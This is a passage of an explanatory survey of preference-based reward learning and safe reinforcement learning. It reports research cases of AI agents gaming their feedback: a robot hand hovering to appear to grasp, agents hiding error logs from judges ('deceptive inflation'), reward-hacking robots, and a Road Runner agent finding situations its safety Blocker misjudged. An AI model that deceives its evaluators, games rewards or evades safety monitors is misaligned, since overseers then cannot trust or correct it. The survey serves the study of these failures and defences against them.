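where V is the best return available from a given situation. The first car starts safe, with V = 0, and ends with a crash it can no longer avoid, with V = −100. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts in a position where a scrape is the best it can manage, so V = −5, and it ends safe. Its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same Bradley–Terry formula, and it predicts that people will prefer the scrape.

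Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences that they collected from 50 participants about a delivery van on a grid of roads. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, which means it gave the answer a person actually chose a probability of roughly 57 percent. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62, or roughly 54 percent, and guessing had a loss of 0.69, or 50 percent. The regret model did better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Both models produced near-optimal policies from large sets of comparisons, and the regret model did so more often from small sets.

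The regret model assumes that judges can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful where they lack expertise. The instructions judges receive probably matter as well. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This means judging by partial return, so a contractor who followed the instruction strictly would have to choose the car heading for the wall.

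*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the mistake of fitting one model when people follow the other. Lin and Brown cite work showing that, in theory, this does little harm. If people judge decisions, the fitted "reward" is close to zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action, so an agent that maximises it will still choose the best actions.

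Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot fix the reward's zero point. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes both clips' totals equally, so the predicted preferences stay the same. This matters if a task ends when the agent reaches a goal. A reward of −1 per step makes the agent hurry, while a reward of +1 per step fits the comparisons just as well but makes it best for the agent never to arrive. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length. For a task that has to end, such as a car journey, the designer must set the zero point some other way.

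### When judges cannot see what matters

Unlike in the cases so far, the judges in one of the 2017 experiments did not see everything relevant. They watched through a single camera as a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which let the judges estimate depth.

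The people judging the hand could have noticed that something was wrong, but a video may not show force at all. Suppose a robot picks up fragile objects, and a gentle success looks exactly like a forceful one. People asked to compare the two will split evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means the two have equal rewards, so the fitted reward is the same for both, even if the reward model receives the force as an input.

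Any small advantage can then determine which grip the robot learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gentle success is really worth 3, a forceful one −7 because it damages the object, and a dropped object 0. The judges can't tell the two kinds of success apart but believe that 90 percent are gentle, so they value any success at 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2. If the gentle grip holds 85 percent of the time and the forceful grip 95 percent, their expected returns under the fitted reward are 1.7 and 1.9, while their true values are 2.55 and −6.65. Training will favour the forceful grip, and observers of the finished robot will see a higher success rate.

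Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, from the standard versions of their robotics tasks because judges cannot see torque directly. This made the comparison with the true reward fair, but the good robotics results therefore do not show whether the method can learn a reward that depends on quantities judges cannot see.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case in which people judge from partial observations. With enough comparisons, the fitted return of a trajectory equals the judge's estimate of its return, given what the judge saw, so the agent learns to maximise that estimate. If the resulting policy looks better than the truly best policy but is actually worse, judges must either overestimate it more than they would the best policy or underestimate it less. The paper calls the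 first case deceptive inflation. It calls the second overjustification when the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated.

Their examples use an agent that installs software while a human judge reads the log. In the first, the agent can hide error messages. A judge who sees no error may suspect a hidden failure or may think the agent never tried. If the judge is not suspicious enough, hiding errors earns the most reward. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, and a judge who is too suspicious assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that the judge would rather not read. Telling judges to be more sceptical can replace the first failure with the second.

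"Deceptive" here does not imply intent by the agent. The robot with the forceful grip meets the definition because the camera never showed the force, even though the robot did nothing to hide it.

### Remedies for partial observation

The simplest remedy is to show people more information, as OpenAI did with the white lines. A force gauge next to the video would let judges tell the two grips apart. But the designer has to know that force matters before adding the gauge, and a designer who knows that could also write down a limit on force. Extra displays seem most useful when the designer knows which quantity matters but not how much of it is acceptable in each situation.

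Another remedy is to model what the judge believes and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four test cases with simulated judges whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three cases and the standard method in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck because, according to the theory, the judges' answers did not contain enough information to guarantee success.

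The force example shows how information can be missing even when the designer knows the judges' beliefs perfectly. Their answers reveal that a success looks worth 2, which tells the designer only that

0.9 × (gentle value) + 0.1 × (forceful value) = 2.

The true values of 3 and −7 satisfy this, but so do 0 and 20, and an agent trained on the second pair would use force whenever it could. More comparisons of the same videos will not help distinguish the two pairs. In other cases, including the one with the long logs, the answers determine the return. Lang and colleagues prove that in those cases, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

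Nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment, so it isn't realistic to model a person's beliefs about all of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead models a person's beliefs about the features that matter to them. It separates three obstacles: the person may not see the whole trajectory, may be unable to work out its features even after seeing all of it, and may be unable to turn those features into a number. A better camera removes only the first obstacle. For example, an engineer who has every line of a long log may still not know whether the installation worked. But the main theory assumes that the person's evaluation of each observation is fully known, so it doesn't yet give designers a way to get those evaluations from real people.

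Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives that need no model of the judge. The first is to inspect a small sample fully and combine those judgements with others made without full inspection. For the robot, someone would check some of the objects for damage. The second is to let people question the system about what it did, which would require a reliable way to find out what a neural network represents. Full inspection of a sample seems the better choice for now.

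### Features that happen to go with success

A reward model can also learn the wrong reward when judges see everything and make no mistakes. It must infer which features of a clip explain people's choices, and it may rely on a feature that merely accompanied success in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, a type of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a chance correlation.

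Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward misidentification under favourable conditions. They took simulated tasks with a known true reward and trained an expert policy on each. To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They compared all pairs of 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task, and used the true reward to decide each one. They then fitted a reward model to the comparisons, trained a policy on it, and scored the policy with the true reward.

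| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | What the robot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | Fold its arm and spin |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | Move the spoon towards and behind the head |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | Turn the end of its arm in circles |

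The failure came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning. On the reaching task, the reward model gave the spinning robot 45.0 and the expert 3.4, so training had found behaviour that the model scored highly.

In nearly all the feeding robot's training trajectories, the spoon approached from in front of the face. While the spoon stays in front, the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth agrees with the distance between them, so the reward model could use the signed difference instead of the distance. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance starts to rise again but the signed difference keeps falling. The new test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training pairs, so high accuracy on them could not show which quantity the model had learned. The spinning robot exploited a slight correlation between speed and reward,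 at speeds the training data did not contain.

As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent, while success at scratching stayed below 2 percent. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on the reaching task, but it did not help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading input. Performance on scratching improved sharply once the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched correctly, though this amounts to writing part of the specification by hand.

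Missing inputs were just as damaging. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward model had all the relevant inputs, but only 4.0 percent of the time when the model lacked information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Unlike in the force example, the answers took account of the food, but the reward model could not.

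Tien and colleagues looked for tasks that show the problem, so their results don't indicate how common it is. On another task, which mostly rewards a simulated robot for running forwards, the learned reward was roughly right given enough comparisons. Real judges would probably make the problem worse. When the simulated judges made errors, the policies got much worse, though accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. One reward model with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to a worse policy than another with 98.5 percent.

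They also tried two general repairs. One used a second network to estimate how unlike the training data the agent's behaviour was, and penalised it accordingly. The agent learned to exploit that network too and did even worse. The other repair, which had worked on Pong, was to collect more comparisons on new behaviour. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten fresh trajectories from the current policy, then updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the policy still performed badly.

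## Teaching an agent what is dangerous

Each round of comparisons begins with the agent acting. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, point out that with existing methods the agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can label it. This is harmless in a video game, but a mobile robot could drive into a ditch, and a program could send an embarrassing email to someone's boss.

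A designer can teach an agent what is dangerous without damaging anything real by having a person block the dangerous action just before it happens, or by having a learned simulator produce the dangerous clip. If the designer already has recordings of dangerous behaviour, the problem is that people's judgements of them usually mix safety with how well the agent does the task.

### Blocking the action

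The safety driver in the Renault protected the car, but all the car got from an intervention was a shorter episode. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, turn each intervention into a training example for a second program:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a person looks at it before anything happens.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
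3. The program stores every situation and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier, the Blocker, learns to predict these labels.
5. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, the person stops watching and the Blocker takes over permanently.

The overseer decides which actions are catastrophic without a written definition. These are actions the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, the researchers made the Blocker very cautious at first, then relaxed it just enough for the agent to learn the task.

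They tested this on three Atari games and had to declare which outcomes were catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent, watching every frame of slowed-down play for about 4.5 hours. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

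Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Many real accidents cannot be avoided that late. Once a car is sliding towards a junction, for example, the overseer may have no safe action left to substitute. The method also requires a task slow enough for a person to react.

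### Why a large penalty was not enough

The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but whose actions were not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate never seemed to reach zero.

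In Pong, the agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it learns other things. An agent that avoids the zone no longer receives the penalty, and later training can erase the lesson. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten, and it attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. When the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action, it attempted none.

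It is hard to choose the size of a penalty, and even a large enough one can fail because the agent has to repeat the mistake from time to time to remember it. A permanent Blocker does not have this problem. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had first trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

### How the Blocker failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player runs away from a coyote. An agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because that position looks unlike the others in the game. The death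 rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so ordinary labelling mistakes explained much of the failure. The underlying difficulty remained, because when a catastrophe earns reward, the agent's trial and error becomes a search for situations that the Blocker misjudges, and that search continues long after people stop labelling.

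### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours of the person's time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted catastrophes that rarely from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

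A safer agent makes the Blocker take more human time to train. A designer who starts with a fairly careful agent, as anyone working with a real car would, has to watch a lot of uneventful driving. Dangers that come late in a task also add to the watching time. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and the researchers estimate that watching them would take a person at least a year. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale even to other Atari games.

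They suggest several ways to save time. An agent could look for catastrophes early on, while the overseer is there to block them. The overseer could also record why an action was catastrophic, which takes longer per example but might let the Blocker learn from fewer examples. Or a program could call the overseer only when the agent gets close to danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. That program must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it has to be as reliable as the Blocker.

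### An agent that asks first

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) had the agent ask for help in unfamiliar surroundings. The agent asks with probability p to the power f, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings and p is chosen by the designer. When it asks, it offers two possible actions, and the human "parent" picks one, accepts either or rejects both. The agent then trains its policy to predict the parent's choices, without a reward model. In familiar surroundings, it acts freely and records clips for the parent to compare later.

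With p at 0.5, an agent that has asked three times will ask again with a probability of 12.5 percent. With p at 0.99, the probability is still 97 percent. Frye and Feige tested both settings in the island world that Leike and colleagues used, where stepping into the water ends the episode. The figures are averages over 1,000 trials, up to the point where the agent had learned the best policy:

| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterwards |
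|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Comparisons only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Asking, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Asking, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The most cautious agent needed about as many human answers as the agent that relied on comparisons. Because it asked before acting, it died less than once per trial on average, compared with 47 times for the other agent.

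An agent that copies its parent's choices might never do better than the parent. Frye and Feige address this by gradually lengthening the clips, so that the parent can see what an unfamiliar action leads to. In a garden world, the parent's route watered about two plants per episode, while ordinary reinforcement learning watered more than five. An agent whose clips grew from one step to four, with 1,000 questions at each length, came close to the reinforcement learning result.

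The "parent" in all these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. The agent's surroundings consisted of the four neighbouring cells, so it could easily tell whether it had been somewhere similar before. This would be much harder for a self-driving car, because a junction it has crossed 50 times may still look familiar when a child is standing beside it.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

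Leike and Reddy describe a method called ReQueST, in which people label dangers that have not happened. The method uses recordings of the real environment, such as random movements or safe demonstrations by an expert, to train a simulator that predicts the result of each action. It then generates trajectories in the simulator, and a person gives each step a reward. These rewards are used to train a set of reward models. The agent starts work in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with the rewards the models predict, and it plans its actions with the same simulator.

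Random simulated trajectories would mostly waste the person's time, so the program searches for useful ones, in four ways:

- It looks for behaviour on which the reward models disagree most, since an answer there is likely to change their predictions.
- It looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward. If the result is bad, the person has caught a case of reward hacking before the agent could act on it.
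- It looks for behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which brings in examples of unsafe states.
- It looks for behaviour unlike anything it has asked about before, whatever the predicted reward.

In a car-racing game, the fully trained system produced a recognisable example of each kind of search. The car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down, followed the road round a bend, left the road as quickly as it could, or stood still. Each search can also find cases that the others miss. If all the reward models give a ditch a reward of zero, searching for high rewards, low rewards or disagreement would not lead to the ditch, but searching for novelty might.

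The first experiment used a flat world with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, and in the test it started in the upper right corner, close to it. Agents trained with methods that learn from real behaviour found the goal and stopped exploring, so they never learned about the trap and crashed in most test runs. With ReQueST, a person had given feedback on imaginary visits to the trap, and the crash rate fell to zero. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the full paper on the method, reports that ReQueST reached at least twice the final performance of methods adapted from earlier work.

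The users in these experiments were also simulated. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the method with real people. Human contractors supplied all the data for a task in which an agent collects objects in a three-dimensional world, seen in the first person. The simulator learned from safe human trajectories and had to predict images. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. The method can therefore work with real judges and fairly complex images, but a tenfold reduction would not be enough where even one accident is unacceptable.

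### When the simulator is wrong

This method depends on a good simulator, which is hard to build from the safest data. Recordings of careful driving contain no skids, so a simulator trained on them has to extrapolate what a skid looks like. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that good simulators are hard to get for visual tasks with complex dynamics.

Some errors only waste time, such as when the search for informative behaviour leads to images that make no sense. This can happen because the search isn't confined to realistic behaviour, and a person's labels for such images give the reward model little information about the world. Leike and Reddy can keep the search closer to realistic behaviour, but the questions then become less informative, and the best compromise depends on the task.

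Other errors are dangerous because the images look plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulator has learned from dry roads that a car needs 20 metres to stop. A person watches the simulated car brake 21 metres before a crossing and stop just in time, and rightly labels this as safe. The reward model learns exactly what the person meant, but the agent plans with the same simulator. It therefore also brakes 21 metres before the crossing on a wet road, where the real car needs 35 metres to stop and slides across.

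A simulator can also leave out a danger. If no cyclist appears in the recordings, the program will probably never generate a question about one. People are especially hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues argue that simulating them accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving human interaction are the most safety-critical.

### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

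The remaining methods try to learn the safety requirement separately from the task. A designer can then reuse the requirement in another task or set an explicit limit on it.

An agent can learn what to avoid partly from what people choose not to do. For example, people might always steer a delivery robot around a flower bed, although driving across would be quicker. If the designer knows that they wanted to arrive quickly, the detour suggests that the flower bed is off limits. Given demonstrations and the task reward, inverse constrained reinforcement learning makes this inference systematically by looking for constraints that would explain why the demonstrators gave up reward.

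Lin and Brown point out that the method needs the task reward behind the demonstrations. Without it, the designer can't tell whether the detour avoided a hazard or was just the driver's preferred route. The designer also can't learn from demonstrations about dangers that were far from any high-reward route.

### Asking separately about safety

Another option is to ask people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as in Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method for language models that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, once on each criterion. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model from the harmlessness comparisons. Training then maximises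 the reward subject to a limit on the cost.

Comparisons between answers do not fix the zero point of a cost, just as they do not fix that of a reward, so they cannot show which answers are over the limit. People therefore also label answers as harmful or harmless. Each label works like a comparison between the answer and an imaginary one exactly at the limit.

Liu and colleagues list several weaknesses of this arrangement. Two fitted models can be wrong instead of one, there is no ground truth to check them against, and they may fail on answers unlike those people judged. Separate questions do keep a helpful tone from hiding a harmful answer in a single overall score, provided people can judge one quality without the other influencing them.

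### Labels for whole stretches of behaviour

Chirra and colleagues take the task reward as given and learn only the cost. An evaluator watches a complete trajectory, which the program then cuts into segments. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. This is quicker than labelling every moment, but it doesn't show which moment was unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues label every step in a segment as safe or unsafe according to the segment's own label. The cost function then counts a situation as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The more obvious method is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these to get the probability for the segment, but the product becomes tiny for long segments, which makes training unstable. If each of 100 steps has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the whole segment has a chance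 of less than 0.003 percent.

The method errs towards caution. For example, the cost function will count a safe stretch of road just before a risky junction as dangerous if it appears in 30 unsafe segments and 20 safe ones. However, a truly unsafe situation appears only in unsafe segments, so the method never counts it as safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost, assuming that the evaluator makes no mistakes and the feedback covers every situation. Shorter segments reduce the excess caution but require more labels.

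To save labels, the program shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough new situations. It groups similar situations under one code and counts a situation as new if its code has not come up before, so it asks the evaluator less often as training goes on. The risk is that two situations with the same code differ in an important detail.

In simulated driving and standard safety tasks, the agents did nearly as well as agents that had the true cost function. The researchers could also use a learned cost function to train an agent with a different body from scratch, with no new feedback. However, the evaluator could label unsafe trajectories only after an agent had performed them, so the method suits training in a simulator better than on a road.

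### How comparisons can understate a risk

A cost model that learns from comparisons can make the opposite error and underestimate the expected cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model ranks trajectories well, but a limit on expected cost depends on how large the costs are. In many tasks, a few trajectories are extremely costly, because one collision leaves a robot in a position where more are likely. The Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetrical spread of costs, so its average is too low.

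Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 10, that 90 percent of trips are ordinary and have a cost of 5, and that the other 10 percent are bad and have a cost of 100. The average cost is 14.5, which is 4.5 over the limit. Suppose also that the fitted model places the ordinary trips 5 below the limit and the bad ones 5 above it. This is consistent with every comparison between an ordinary trip and a bad one, and with every label of safe or unsafe. But the fitted average is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4, or 4 below the limit, so training treats the policy as safe.

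Li and colleagues respond by making the model place unsafe trajectories a margin δ above the limit instead of just above it. They prove that this raises the estimated cost of every unsafe trajectory at each stage of training. In the example, moving the bad trips to 35 above the limit would still give an average of −1, but moving them to 55 above would give +1 and correctly show a violation.

Li and colleagues report better safety and higher reward than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. However, the proof shows only that the margin raises the estimates, not that it makes them accurate. People who compare two trips or label one unsafe don't specify how many ordinary trips a collision is worth. The designer partly sets that number by hand when choosing δ.

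### What a crowd agrees on

Methods that ask separately about safety need someone to ask the right questions. Most existing comparisons don't separate safety from people's other preferences, and they often come from people with different goals. Lin and Brown look for what those people have in common.

They assume that each user's reward has two parts. One depends on the user's own goal, such as the destination or speed they prefer. The other is the same for everyone: a penalty of K for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Write M for the largest amount by which any user's goal can raise or lower the reward of one step, and L for the number of steps. Over a whole trajectory, the goal part lies between −LM and LM, so two trajectories can differ in it by at most 2LM. If

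K > 2LM,

one unsafe step outweighs any difference in how well the trajectories serve the user's goal. With 100 steps and M = 1, for example, K has to exceed 200. Every user then prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one.

Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to enough of these comparisons will also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. The proof relies on an earlier result that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons from people with different preferences orders trajectories by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a trajectory would win against all the others. If everyone prefers A to B, then A wins at least as often as B against any third trajectory, and it also beats B. A therefore has the higher count, however much people disagree about everything else.

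The assumption is strong because it means that no user would accept a single unsafe step for any gain in the task, and that everyone agrees on which steps are unsafe. That may be true of hitting a pedestrian, but it is clearly false of driving slightly over the speed limit.

### The majority's goals come along too

The fitted reward also contains people's goals, weighted by how much data each user supplied. A second theorem shows how far this can go. Take n trajectories and look at the pairs on which users disagree. Let m be the smallest number of trajectories that the largest group of users ranks between the two members of any such pair. If that group's share of the data is greater than

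(n − 1) / (m + n),

the fitted reward ranks all the trajectories exactly as that group does, and the other users' goals have no effect on the order. With 100 trajectories, the threshold is 99 percent if m is 0 and about 71 percent if m is 40. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller majority can still bias the reward.

To test this, Lin and Brown used ten times as much data for one goal as for the others. In one task, the majority wanted a simulated robot to keep its speed at 0 and a minority wanted a speed of 5, but both wanted it to avoid forbidden areas. The fitted reward was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, as the first theorem predicts. It also overvalued the majority's trajectories relative to the minority's.

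This becomes a problem when a designer adds the fitted reward to the reward for a new task. Agents did the new tasks well but were often unsafe when the crowd's reward had a weight of 0.1, while at 0.9 they were safe but did well only on tasks that matched what the majority wanted. No single weight can fix this, because the crowd's reward combines safety and the majority's goals in one number.

### Combining skills instead of rewards

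Lin and Brown address this by reusing the crowd's behaviour instead of its reward. A program sorts the comparisons into groups that each seem to reflect one goal, then learns a policy, or skill, for each group. All the skills should avoid unsafe steps, since all the users did. For a new task, another policy learns which skill to use at each moment. It maximises only the new task's reward, but it can act only through the skills, which stay fixed.

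The main comparison covers six simulated environments. On the reward scale, a random policy scores 0 and a method given the true safety penalty scores 1. On the cost scale, an agent that ignores safety scores 1.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
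| Combined skills, learned without a reward model | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward plus a reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining skills does better than adding rewards on average, but not in every environment. In the Circle environment, adding rewards earned more (1.09, against about 0.9 for combining skills), and neither method had any safety cost. Combining skills helped most when the data were unbalanced. Its average results then changed by less than 0.02, while those from adding rewards worsened by at least 0.1.

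The last row of the table is probably the most useful for a designer who has not yet collected data. When people judged safety alone, adding the two rewards worked about as well as having the true safety penalty. Combining skills is a way to recover from mixed data, so a designer who can ask about safety separately may not need it.

Lin and Brown also ran a small test modelled on a language model, with one query and three kinds of response, each with safe and harmful versions. One simulated user supplied 80 percent of the comparisons. An agent trained only on the new task earned a reward of 0.95 with a safety cost of 0.24. Combining skills reduced the safety cost to zero but also lowered the reward to 0.75.

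All the preferences in the six environments came from programs that knew the true rewards. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, the agents became less safe but did their tasks about as well as before. A designer who monitored only task performance would not notice the loss of safety. The recordings included runs by agents trained without any safety penalty, so agents had to behave dangerously, though only in simulation, before the crowd could judge that behaviour.

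### Staying safe while collecting feedback

A method that ends with a safe policy may still run unsafe ones during training. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithms, which learn from people's judgements without fitting a reward model, eventually get close to the best policy that respects the limit. But they adjust a multiplier, so they can break the limit during training, like the constrained methods described earlier. One of the algorithms also runs slightly altered versions of the policy to find out which changes people prefer, and those versions may be unsafe too.

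Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that people see during training to respect the limits, including the altered versions. In place of a multiplier, they use a log barrier. With a single limit, training maximises

(helpfulness) + η log(margin),

where the margin is how far the policy is inside the limit and η is a small constant. As the margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without bound. The push away from the limit is proportional to η divided by the margin, so with η at 0.1 it is 0.1 when the margin is 1 and 10 when the margin is 0.01.

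Nobody can observe the margin directly, so the algorithm estimates it from people's answers. In each round, it runs the current policy, and several evaluators judge whether each trajectory is acceptable. If 73 percent say yes, the Bradley–Terry formula puts that trajectory about 1 inside the limit. The algorithm averages these estimates and uses a pessimistic version of the average. It then makes small random changes to the policy and runs each altered version with the same random numbers as the original. Evaluators compare the two trajectories and say which is more helpful and which is more harmless. The algorithm uses their answers to choose which direction to move in, and keeps each step too short to cross the limit.

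Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs stays within the limits. In tests on a synthetic problem and a language-model task, the algorithm stayed within them throughout. A multiplier-based method repeatedly exceeded the limit but got closer to the best possible reward.

Like any limit on an average, the guarantee permits an occasional terrible trajectory. It also needs a starting policy that the designer already knows to be safe, and people whose answers follow the assumed formula. The number of human answers is a serious obstacle too. If ε is the acceptable error and d is the number of adjustable values in the policy, the bound grows roughly as

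1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷.

Halving the error multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling the size of the policy multiplies the second by 32. The true requirement may be far below the bound, but a policy with only 1,000 adjustable values has a d⁵ of 10¹⁵. The theorem is therefore much better evidence that safe collection is possible than that it is practical with a large neural network.

### Choosing between a person, a simulator and separate labels

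Blocking suits tasks where danger is visible early enough to prevent and dangerous attempts are common enough for a person to collect examples in a few hours. An industrial robot arm moving slowly near a fragile object would be a good candidate. Blocking would be a poor fit for motorway driving, because accidents develop quickly and a competent driver rarely comes close to one.

A simulator is more attractive for rare dangers because it can produce 100 near-collisions in an afternoon, but it needs reliable predictions in the situations that safe recordings leave out. Engineers may be able to supply those predictions themselves when the danger comes from well-understood physics, but a person ready to intervene is probably still necessary when it comes from how other people react.

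Separate safety labels solve a different problem, and a designer can combine them with either approach. The labels must come from people who can say what was unsafe without being swayed by how well the task went, and who roughly agree with one another. These people also need examples of danger to label, which have to come from a simulator, blocked attempts or past accidents. If a designer is going to pay people to watch such examples, adding a separate question about safety costs little, and the results from Lin and Brown suggest that leaving it out is hard to make up for later.

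## Checking a reward before training on it

Whether a designer writes a reward by hand or fits it to people's judgements, the usual test is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe several problems with this test. Training takes a lot of computation, and if the agent behaves badly, the learning algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. An agent can also behave well during the test even though the reward is wrong. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A when it can, as people want, but where A is out of reach it goes to C instead of B.

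A designer can find many faults with a page of arithmetic instead. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks:

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that pay for a way of driving instead of a result |
| 2. Preference orderings | Two trajectories that the reward ranks the opposite way from almost everyone |
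| 3. Indifference points | The crash risk at which driving and staying parked earn the same |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more than the same run without it |
| 5. Missing attributes | Results that people care about and no term measures |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights that someone adjusted until the agent behaved |
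| 8. Incomplete specification | Unstated details, such as when an episode ends |

A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for information the papers left out.

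### Paying for results

The rule behind the first check is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Reward shaping deliberately breaks this rule to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguably in two more. The paper on the Renault that learned from its safety driver's interventions was one of the four that didn't use shaping.

Under the shaped rewards, cars gained points for overtaking or keeping their distance, and lost points for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes. The habits this encourages are mostly sensible, but each is wrong in some situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. The designers of one racing agent reported that it did not take the best line around the track, partly because their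 reward kept it in the middle.

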